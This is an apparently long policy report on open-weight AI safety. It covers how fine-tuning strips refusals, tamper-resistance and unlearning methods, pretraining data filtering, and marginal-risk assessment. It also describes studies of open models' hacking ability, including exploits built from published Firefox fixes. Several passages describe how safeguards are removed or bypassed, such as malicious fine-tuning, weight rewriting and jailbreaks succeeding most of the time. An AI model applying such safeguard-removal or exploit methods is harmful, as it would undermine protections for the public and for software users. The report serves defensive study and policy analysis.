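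Researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that pretraining uses so much more data than safety training that any further training tends to pull a model back towards its earlier behaviour. Others blame a few unusual examples in the harmless data, or training settings that change the weights too aggressively. *When Safety Routing Breaks* suggests that ordinary fine-tuning disrupts the switch, which would explain why refusals are easy to lose but possible to restore.

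A company that fine-tunes an open model, for example to make a maths tutor, has to repeat the safety tests afterwards, because the original developer's results no longer describe its model. It can also use a fine-tuning method designed to protect refusals, such as the one in *RefusalGuard*, which kept both models much safer during the maths training. This method may make the model less capable. In a separate test with harmful training data, Qwen2.5 7B scored 63.5% on GSM8K with this method and 72.5% with ordinary fine-tuning. Such methods help only teams that want to keep the refusals, since an attacker won't use them.

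### Training a model to resist tampering

To protect a model from people who want the refusals gone, a developer has to build the resistance into the weights before release. One approach is to rehearse the attack. During training, the developer simulates someone tampering with the model, checks how the altered copy behaves, and adjusts the original weights so that the same tampering would achieve less. In general form, training looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

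$$L_{\text{useful}}(\theta) + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{A}\left[L_{\text{safe}}(A(\theta))\right]$$

Here $A$ is an attack the developer simulates, and $A(\theta)$ is the weights after that attack. $L_{\text{safe}}$ is high when the attacked model helps with harmful requests, and $L_{\text{useful}}$ is high when the original model does badly at ordinary tasks. $\mathbb{E}_A$ is the average over the simulated attacks, and $\lambda$ sets how much tamper resistance counts relative to usefulness.

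The weakness of this approach is that developers can prepare a model only for attacks they have thought of and have the resources to simulate, while attackers can use others. Casper and colleagues note that existing methods each cover a narrow range of attacks.

Developers of these defences often report that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of examples of harmful training. But according to Casper and colleagues, independent testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most, where a step is one update of the weights. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The UK AI Security Institute says that a few dozen training examples can undo current methods in minutes.

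*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of tampering. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had hardened. The team tried 40 settings for each model and each kind of tampering. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test by no more than 10%, because a model too damaged to be useful isn't much of a threat.

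Every model, including all five hardened ones, failed against at least one attack, with harmfulness rising above 0.74 on a scale from 0 (no help) to 1 (specific and convincing help). This is a worst-case test, and few people would try 40 settings for each of nine methods. A defence could fail it and still slow down an amateur, but a developer making a decision about a dangerous model can't assume that only amateurs will want it.

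### Making a trained model forget

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge of a subject from a trained model while keeping everything else. One widely tested method, RMU, retrains the model so that text about the unwanted subject produces meaningless internal signals, while other text produces the same signals as before. Circuit breaking similarly scrambles the model's internal activity when signs of the unwanted knowledge appear.

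Knowledge that safety training seems to have removed comes back quickly, without an attacker having to teach it again from the beginning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) took models protected by circuit breaking and fine-tuned them on ordinary Wikipedia text, with no focus on biology, and the protection soon stopped working. The models could hardly have relearned specialist biology from that text, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

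### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford mainly studied what happens if a model never learns the material, and first released their results in 2025. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens of text. The models shared one design but differed in how strictly the researchers had filtered out text about dual-use biology.

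The filter first compared every training document with a list of terms that a language model had collected from 24,453 documents on the subject. More than 90% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. A small classifier then processed the rest and removed those it rated as likely to be about the unwanted material. Because the classifier processed so few documents, it used less than 1% as much compute as training. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100s.

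The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, more than 8% of the total, including a lot of harmless science. The filtered models still did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests of knowledge, reasoning and language. They did no better than random guessing on the version of the WMDP biology test that is harder to pass by spotting patterns in the answer options.

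To simulate an attack, the researchers then trained the models on the 24,453 biology documents, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times longer than models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. Harmless fine-tuning didn't raise the filtered models' biology scores.

Filtering failed when the missing information was in the prompt. The test used 1,000 questions that a non-expert would find hard alone but trivial with a particular scientific abstract. Given the abstract, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking made them fail even with the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. This is a serious limitation now that people routinely connect models to search tools, which can find the papers.

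Anyone who can run 100 steps can run a few thousand more at little extra cost, and O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that 10,000 is a lot. They hope that data will be the main obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create and a truly dangerous collection would require rarer expertise. Their experiment also covered only one size of model, without chat training, and tested only harmless stand-in knowledge, using multiple-choice questions.

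### Later experiments

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that filtering training data works better as models get bigger. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed individual tokens, so a document about something else could lose only its medical phrases. An unfiltered model could match the medical ability of their largest filtered model with about 7,000 times less compute, compared with only about 30 times less when they filtered whole documents.

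Casper and colleagues suggested that suppressing knowledge during pretraining might have a longer-lasting effect than suppressing it afterwards. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried this in *DETER*, again with medicine. They filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data, but every 50 steps they used some of those documents to train the model to predict medical text worse.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Filtering viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but left their other abilities largely unchanged. As with Rathi and Radford's models, the effect was stronger in larger models.

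| Experiment | Safeguard | Largest model | Further training needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Filtering biology text | 6.9 billion parameters | Up to about 300 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Filtering medical text | 1 billion | 0.10 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Filtering and suppression | 1 billion | 2.09 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Filtering viral proteins | 3 billion | Processor time worth up to about $80 |

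The first figure comes from Maiwald and colleagues' reading of Deep Ignorance. The token counts aren't directly comparable because the experiments used different tests. Glarou and Jaggi stopped once the filtered model could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered one, which probably depends partly on learning how such articles are written. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions.

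All of these attacks are cheap. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one attack on a Deep Ignorance model would take about ten processor-hours, or roughly $50. Suppression made Glarou and Jaggi's largest model about 20 times harder to retrain than filtering alone, but training a model of that size on 2.09 million tokens still takes less than a minute at the processor speed Maiwald and colleagues assume. More promisingly, the advantage grew with model size, from about 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. If it kept growing, it could matter for models hundreds of times bigger, but Glarou and Jaggi tested nothing above 1 billion parameters.

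### A challenge to the Deep Ignorance result

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that the apparent durability of filtering comes largely from how the model's weights are written. Two sets of weights can give identical answers to everything and still respond differently to further training. The researchers rewrote the filtered Deep Ignorance model in an equivalent form, using almost no resources, and then trained it on WMDP biology questions.

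After 293 steps, the rewritten model answered 69.3% of its training questions correctly. The unfiltered model reached 68.9%, and the filtered model in its original form reached 58.5%. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance after accounting for this.

That goes further than their results do. On questions the models hadn't trained on, the rewritten model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered one 60.0%, so about 40% of the original gap remained. Those averages are also uncertain because each model had only three runs. The attack was far shorter than the 10,000 steps in the original experiment, and only the filtered model was sped up. Still, the result casts doubt on training steps as a measure of security, because an attacker can start from whichever form of the model learns fastest.

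Other evidence also shows that filtering can fail. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which the filtering in OpenAI's gpt-oss proved ineffective. They add that developers often don't say how much data they removed, which makes it hard to tell why some filters work and others don't. Even so, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, call data curation and filtering the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. That ranking still seems right, though the other safeguards are weak.

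### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for knowledge but not for tendencies. Scientific know-how consists of precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, so removing those documents leaves a gap in the model's knowledge. A model doesn't need any particular fact to be abusive or to comply with a criminal's request. Consistent with this, filtering out toxic text to make models safer has had mixed results and has sometimes made them easier to manipulate.

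Hacking is harder to prevent by filtering training data, because it relies heavily on the general skill that makes a model useful to programmers. Casper and colleagues list this overlap among the open problems for filtering. A filter broad enough to prevent hacking would probably ruin the model as a programming assistant. A hacking agent can also run its code, see what went wrong and try again, so it can make up for some of what was filtered out.

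Filtering out one subject also makes a model worse at related ones, even in biology and medicine. When Glarou and Jaggi suppressed medicine, their largest model also got worse at biology questions, by about a seventh as much as at medical ones. For hacking, the related subject is programming, which is one of the main reasons people pay for AI models.

### Why a fine-tuning team can't filter

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so a team that fine-tunes someone else's base model is too late. The model has already read the text. To filter it out, the team would have to repeat the pretraining, and a rough calculation shows what that involves. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which for a Deep Ignorance model comes to

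$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^{9}) \times (5.5 \times 10^{11}) \approx 2.3 \times 10^{22}$$

operations. With Maiwald and colleagues' assumptions about processor speed and price, that is about 19,000 H100-hours, or $75,000. This is a small model by current standards, and a leading one would cost vastly more.

Unless a team starts from a base model whose training data someone else has filtered, unlearning is its main way to deal with dangerous knowledge already in the weights, and unlearning can be reversed quickly.

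### The safety gap

Dombrowski and colleagues use the term "safety gap" for what removal unlocks. It is a model's effective dangerous capability with its safeguards removed minus the same capability with them intact. They estimate effective dangerous capability by multiplying two numbers: the share of WMDP questions the model gets right, $a$, and the share of dangerous requests it complies with, $c$. The gap is then

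$$G = a_{\text{removed}}\,c_{\text{removed}} - a_{\text{intact}}\,c_{\text{intact}} \approx a\,(c_{\text{removed}} - c_{\text{intact}})$$

The approximation works because removing refusals hardly changes $a$.

Knowledge increases with model size. In the Llama 3 family, biology scores rose from about 55% at 1 billion parameters to about 85% at 405 billion. If removing the safety training raised compliance from 5% to 95% in both models, the gap would be about 0.50 for the small one and 0.77 for the large one. Actual compliance varied between models, but the gap did widen with size in Llama 3 and in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The true growth is probably steeper, because random guessing scores 25% on a test with four options, so a score of 55% represents much less knowledge than it seems to.

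Effective dangerous capability stayed below 0.05 for most Llama models, regardless of size, when their refusals were intact. A developer that tested only these versions would therefore see almost no difference in danger between a model that runs on a phone and one that needs a rack of processors.

A small gap between a model's harmful capability before and after its refusals are removed isn't necessarily good, because a model with no refusal training has almost no gap. The gap measures how much of a model's apparent safety depends on refusals, but the capability after removal is a better guide to what a determined attacker would get.

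The evidence comes from two model families that are now old. The measure is also crude, because it relies on the assumption that a model able to recall harmless biology facts will answer dangerous questions equally well. Dombrowski and colleagues accept that this assumption may overstate the danger.

### Whether refusal training is still worth doing

In CBS News, Justin Cappos calls the safeguards on open-weight models effectively meaningless. EleutherAI's blog post *Deep Ignorance* argues more narrowly that suppressing knowledge after training is plausible only when people use a model entirely through interfaces the developer monitors.

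Both are right about people who are willing to alter the weights, but many users never will. Plenty of people use open models through another company's app or website, where they can't access the weights. Refusals work there much as they do on a closed service, and they may be the only protection if the company hasn't added filters. They also matter for people who aren't trying to misuse anything, such as a teenager who asks a chatbot about self-harm and is unlikely to look for an altered copy first.

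The UK AI Security Institute makes a similar case for the filters that some developers release alongside their models. Anyone can switch these off, but they still guard against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and other companies can build on them.

Refusals protect less against casual misuse than they used to. When removing them took expertise, they stopped nearly everyone who lacked it. Thousands of model copies with the refusals removed are now available to download, so a person only needs to know that they exist. Some people will still give up after a refusal, especially if they acted on impulse.

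On balance, refusal training is worth doing, mainly because it takes very little computing compared with pretraining. It therefore doesn't have to prevent much harm to justify the effort. Developers can also combine it with filtering. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did.

### What nobody has measured

There seems to be no published estimate of how many people give up on a harmful request after a refusal and how many go on to find an altered copy. Companies that host open models could measure part of this by checking whether users rephrase the request or leave. Without such figures, neither side can say how much casual misuse refusals prevent. The experiments show that fine-tuning can remove refusals by accident, but it is unclear how often this has happened to companies' own fine-tuned models.

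The most useful missing test of data filtering would use a large, chat-trained model with web access. Casper and colleagues know of no direct comparison on complex tasks between models with and without the relevant knowledge when both can look things up. Human experts are better than novices at searching in their own field, so a lack of knowledge might still limit a model that can search the web.

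The difficulty of getting suitable data is just as uncertain. The estimates of $50 and $80 assume that the attacker already has the data. Filtering is a much better safeguard than those estimates suggest if a trained biologist needs several months to assemble the data, but a poor one if a few public papers are enough.

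## How to measure what a release adds to existing risk

Because refusals are so easy to remove, a developer has to ask how much its model would help without them, when attackers can already search the web and download other models. The answer is the release's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. As a formula, it is

$$\Delta(m) = H(B \cup \{m\}) - H(B)$$

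Here $m$ is the new model, $B$ is the baseline (everything attackers can already use), and $H$ is the expected harm when attackers have a given set of tools. Nobody can measure $H$ directly, so developers compare scores on dangerous-capability tests and assume that a model with a higher score would do more harm.

### The six-step framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted a method from computer security to assess the marginal risk of open models. One of their examples was software that searches automatically for security flaws. It went through six steps:

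1. Name the threat and the people behind it. Here the attackers range from lone hackers to governments.
2. Describe the risk without open models. Attackers already had tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it crashes.
3. Describe the existing defences. Companies protect their systems in layers, run the same tools on their own code, and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attacker who had successfully used one to automate this work.
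5. Ask how easily people could defend against any added risk. Language models could also improve fuzzers and help analysts understand malware.
6. State the assumptions. The main ones were that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that better models would not tip the balance sharply towards attackers.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" concluded that open models posed a low marginal risk in cybersecurity, where they could be used to find software vulnerabilities automatically. Using the same steps, it found a considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent. The paper also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left out part of the analysis. Those studies could still have been right about the danger, but they hadn't shown that open models increased it.

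The conclusion about hacking is now out of date because it was based on AI models from 2024, which could do very little hacking by themselves. The sixth step is still useful because it lists the assumptions to recheck as models improve. As its authors acknowledge, the framework doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against the risk, and it can't account for a risk that nobody has thought of.

### Why the baseline changes the answer

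Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can seem to add a lot of risk or none, depending on the comparison. Z.ai reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for building exploits, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. Compared with a web search, which can't build an exploit, nearly all of the model's ability is new. The increase is about 22 points over Kimi K3, an open model from a month earlier that scored 32% when UK AISI and CAISI tested it. Compared with Anthropic's closed Mythos Preview, which scored 57.2% in tests by CAISI, GLM-5.3 adds nothing.

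But CAISI tested Mythos Preview with its system-level safeguards off, and Anthropic had let only selected organisations use the model, so an ordinary criminal had no such access. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that, in tests at Anthropic, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells Claude, so it has an interest in this result, but other testers also found that GLM-5.3 rarely refuses hacking tasks.

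A developer should compare its model with the best open model to find out whether withholding its own would deny attackers anything. It should also compare the model with a closed one that has its safeguards on, to find out what publishing the weights adds over running the same model as a service. The developer should test those safeguards too, because hosting a model adds little protection if anyone can jailbreak it.

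The result also depends on how skilled the attacker is, and Zhang warns that comparisons can mislead when the testers don't share a baseline.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is probably the fullest public attempt to measure marginal risk before a release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used malicious fine-tuning, in which a developer trains its own model to be as capable as possible in a dangerous field. They applied OpenAI's best reinforcement-learning methods to the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

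The team first used further training to bring the model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to zero while preserving its general abilities. They then trained the model separately for biology and for hacking.

For biology, the model practised using a web browser, answered specialist questions, and looked for errors the team had put into laboratory protocols. The team compared it with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that had its refusals removed. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could meaningfully help beginners create known biological threats.

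| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge (practical know-how that is rarely written down) | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in protocols) | Worse | Slightly better than R1 |
| Long written answers about creating a threat | Worse | Too close to separate |
| TroubleshootingBench (problems with unpublished protocols) | Worse | Clearly better |
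| Four tests by SecureBio, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points better than R1 with web browsing |

The trained model beat OpenAI's estimate of expert performance on the long written answers, but not on debugging protocols. The most worrying result is that gpt-oss did significantly better than the other open models on TroubleshootingBench, even before the malicious fine-tuning. Scientists with PhDs wrote the benchmark's questions from protocols they had used themselves and that aren't available online, so a model can't look up the answers.

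For hacking, the model trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. It could use a terminal and a browser, with websites that gave away solutions blocked. After training, its scores on professional-level challenges were slightly higher, but within the margin of error and still below o3's. In five simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time or giving up too early on a promising approach. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching code offline but would probably alert the owner of a live system.

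Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but did not significantly advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. In the paper's version for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) said they believe the net new harm from the release "is limited". Thinking Machines later made a similar comparison for Inkling.

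### What the gpt-oss study leaves open

The team didn't give the other open models the same training, so it underestimated what an attacker could get from them. The comparison therefore probably overstates the risk gpt-oss added, which strengthens the case for releasing it. But other limits may have led the team to underestimate the risk from gpt-oss itself. The training data was fairly small, the tools around the model were simple, and an attacker might have gained more by pretraining the model further on biology text.

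Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals, which the public could not access, as an upper estimate of what someone could get from o3 through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful request into innocent parts. This baseline is generous because it assumes a very persistent user. In hacking, o3 was the only baseline, so the study shows that gpt-oss was weak but not how much it added to what other open models could already do.

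The hacking result doesn't hold for newer models. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and further training alone more than doubled its scores on exploit benchmarks. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so in principle another organisation could have trained them further in a similar way. Tests of GLM-5.2 as released therefore understated what its weights made possible. Z.ai may have spent far more on training than the attacker in OpenAI's study could afford, but Z.ai's result shows that an attempt at worst-case training can miss a large gain.

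### How far open models trail in hacking

Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute's first public estimate for hacking, put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

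The institute used 70 short tasks, including finding flaws, breaking codes and working out how a program functions. A technically minded person with little security experience could do the 18 easiest, while the eight hardest called for ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

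The lag was longer on sustained attacks. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network with about 20 machines, and breaking into it takes 32 steps. The institute estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, while V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even when it came out. These results are weaker evidence than those from the short tasks because the institute has fewer such networks. A model can also stall because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long job, and the scores don't show which.

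Open models were also much cheaper, at least at their developers' advertised prices.

| Cost | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| Full-length network attack | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 |
| Full-length network attack | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| Short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| Short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

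At these prices, $1,000 pays for 80 such tasks with Opus 4.5 and about 3,600 with V4-Pro. A new model can therefore increase risk without being more capable than the old one, because an attacker can afford to try many more targets. Comparing test scores alone would not show this. The saving could be larger or smaller for someone running the model on their own machines, and AISI didn't use the developers' hosting for the open models.

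AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The simulated networks also had no staff defending them and no penalty for setting off alarms. The comparison ends before the large jump closed models made in April 2026 with the release of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so it can't show how soon open models would match it.

### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

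CAISI reached a similar estimate for GLM-5.2. It found the model about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and about as good overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. On 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges, GLM-5.2 solved 39.3%, compared with 48.4% for Opus 4.8 and 70.5% for GPT-5.5. The closed models ran without their system-level safeguards.

In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), the security company Irregular found that the model struggled most with finishing long attacks. Its technical skill on short tasks was comparable to that of GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, but it completed none of the scenarios that needed many dependent steps. It often got through the early stages and then failed to build on them.

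Within about two months, two more open models had scored well above it on ExploitBench. The full benchmark covers 41 flaws and gives credit for each stage of an exploit that a model reaches.

| Model | Access | ExploitBench score | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open weights | 21.4%, later 24% | CAISI, then UK AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Open weights | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | CAISI |
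| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open weights | 54.4% | Z.ai |
| Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | CAISI |

Z.ai scored GLM-5.2 at 24.4%, close to the government testers' figures, so its score for GLM-5.3 is probably roughly comparable with theirs. Axios reports that of the models Z.ai tested, only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol beat GLM-5.3.

Kimi K3 never reached the last stage of an exploit, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the best closed models reached it on about 20 of the 41 flaws. On average, K3 got to step 17 of "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the best American models to step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in.

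In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, close to Mythos Preview's 56 (14%), according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). In a separate Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 failed every time. UK AISI and CAISI found a success rate of about 50% for the best closed models, far above Anthropic's 14% for Mythos Preview, so the testers probably used different settings or counted success differently.

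GLM-5.3 was weaker on long attacks. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that Irregular found it completed three of 13 scenarios at least once. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate test whose scenarios were not identical. GLM-5.3's result is still a clear advance on GLM-5.2.

### Whether the gap is closing

Published estimates of the lag show no clear trend. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the general lag at about three months in October 2025, and Epoch AI found an average of four months for the first part of 2026. For hacking, the firm Lyptus Research estimated 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

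Estimates of the lag differ even for one model. The Straits Times reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) puts the lag at 6 to 7 months, using a broad index of hacking ability. A model that is very good at building exploits may do less well across a wider range of tasks, which could explain some of the difference. AISI's figures are the best evidence that the lag in hacking has narrowed, but they cover GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, not later models.

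### Exploits built from published fixes

When developers of open-source software fix a security flaw, they often publish the corrected code before users receive the update. An attacker can study the fix to find the flaw, then attack people who don't have the update yet. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this for Firefox, which has about 200 million users.

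The model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack let a web page read files from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. The model had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest success took 12 hours. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. Neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model blocked the work, which the researchers had presented as a security exercise.

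The $1,000 leaves out a lot of preparation. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work in total, including building a realistic test environment. Attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second flaw that wasn't public. The researchers reported it to Firefox's maker, Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing.

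The closest published result for a closed model comes from Anthropic, whose Mythos Preview turned 8 of 18 Firefox fixes into exploits that could run an attacker's code. The goals and test conditions differed, so the two results can't establish which model is better. They show that a form of attack that recently needed scarce expertise is now possible with a model anyone can download. By this measure, GLM-5.3 added substantial risk compared with web search, and probably compared with earlier open models, though Ament and colleagues report no results for those.

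### Comparable evidence in biology

No public data series seems to track how far open models lag behind closed ones in dangerous biology. The closest thing to one is the gpt-oss study, which compared models from mid-2025. Zhang notes that the best open and closed models scored within five points of the estimate for human experts on the study's tacit-knowledge test. That suggests a small gap between open and closed models, but it is only one multiple-choice test.

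CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 didn't check whether answers were correct, and CAISI's general science results show only that open models are strong on academic questions. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the three closed models scored between 90.9% and 95.5%. With every model above 90%, the scores reveal little about which is ahead. They also don't measure whether a model can help someone get a failed experiment to work.

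In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies that found language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for a biological attack. Those studies tested much weaker models than today's. A useful update would give some beginners a current open model with its refusals removed, give other beginners only a search engine, and compare how well the two groups did at harmless laboratory tasks. Without such evidence, nobody should assume that the lag of several months measured in hacking also applies to biology.

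### What a lag gives defenders

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models before attackers can download something similar. The defenders in Anthropic's Project Glasswing got Mythos Preview about four months before Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

Finding a flaw protects users only once someone fixes it and they install the fix. Z.ai's search with Chinese security teams found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. Only 53 were public when it launched GLM-5.3, and many of the others were still secret while Z.ai notified the projects. The Firefox experiment shows that a published fix can help attackers if it takes too long to reach users. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship and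 then release them faster. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days to develop an attack from a published fix.

The lag also has to be set against how fast models improve. Lyptus found that since 2024, the length of hacking task that the best models can complete half the time has doubled every 5.7 months, measured by how long a human expert would take. If open models trail by $L$ months and improve at the same rate, the ratio between the longest tasks that closed and open models can handle is

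$$2^{L/5.7}$$

A lag of four months gives a ratio of about 1.6, and seven months about 2.3, so defenders with the best closed models would have an advantage, but not an overwhelming one. The danger can grow even if the lag stays fixed, because if closed models double their ability every six months, open models do too, just later.

The advantage is also limited to defenders who have access to the closed models and time to use them. A hospital that hears about a flaw on the day criminals start exploiting it has had no time to prepare.

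### How small increases add up

The objection that Özcan and colleagues raised to a moving baseline can be written as a sum. If $B_0$ is what attackers could use at the start and $B_n$ is what they can use after $n$ releases, the marginal risks add up to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta(m_i) = H(B_n) - H(B_0)$$

A limit on the risk each release adds therefore doesn't limit the total risk. Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that a series of open releases could gradually raise risk to a dangerous level, even if no single release added much.

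Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best open model scores 30 points on a dangerous-capability test, and a rule lets developers publish models that beat the best open one by up to 2 points. If ten developers in turn each publish a model that beats the previous best by 2 points, the best open model will score 50, even though every release followed the rule.

Developers might not even notice steps this small. CAISI's ExploitBench scores have a standard error of about one point, so the difference between two scores has a 95% margin of error of about 2.8 points. If ten developers in turn each released a model 2 points better than the last, each could honestly attribute the difference to noise, even though the scores would have risen by 20 points in total.

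In hacking, however, open models went from about 24% on ExploitBench in June 2026 to 54% in August, mostly in one jump of 22 points. Even a rule with a moving baseline would have flagged GLM-5.3, if Z.ai had been following one. Accumulation is a flaw in the rule, but so far large jumps in hacking ability have been the more immediate problem.

Three changes to the rule would limit the total. The table applies them to the same invented example, in which the ten models score 32, 34, 36 and so on up to 50.

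| Rule | First release affected |
|---|---|
| At most 2 points above the best open model so far | None |
| Fixed threshold: never above 45 points | The eighth, at 46 |
| Cumulative review once the total increase passes 10 points | The sixth, at 42 |
| Frozen baseline: at most 2 points above the best open model on a chosen date | The second, at 34 |

A fixed threshold is the simplest to explain, and OpenAI used one alongside its comparisons when it checked gpt-oss against its "High" level. It works best when it describes a practical consequence, such as a beginner being able to carry out an attack that used to need an expert. A threshold based only on a test score is easier to check but harder to justify, because nobody knows how much harm a given score represents. A fixed threshold may also become too strict if defences improve.

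Cumulative review is more flexible. Reviewers let small improvements through, then check whether society's defences have kept pace once enough of them have built up. The developer whose release triggers that check may reasonably feel unlucky, because its model is no bigger a step than the earlier ones. Someone also has to track the combined improvement across companies that use different tests.

A frozen baseline catches gradual increases soonest, but it can block a release for little benefit. If one developer ignores the rule and publishes a model that scores 50, keeping another model that scores 50 private denies attackers very little. Updating the baseline once a year would fix this. If every developer followed the rule, the best open model could then improve by at most 2 points a year, but each update would also include in the baseline any models released by developers who ignored the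 rule.

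## Whether open weights have been used to cause harm

People have used open-weight models to cause harm. The evidence is strongest for child sexual abuse imagery and fairly good for hacking. For fraud, terrorism and weapons, most documented cases involve closed models or don't identify the model. This is partly because misuse of a downloaded copy is hard to detect.

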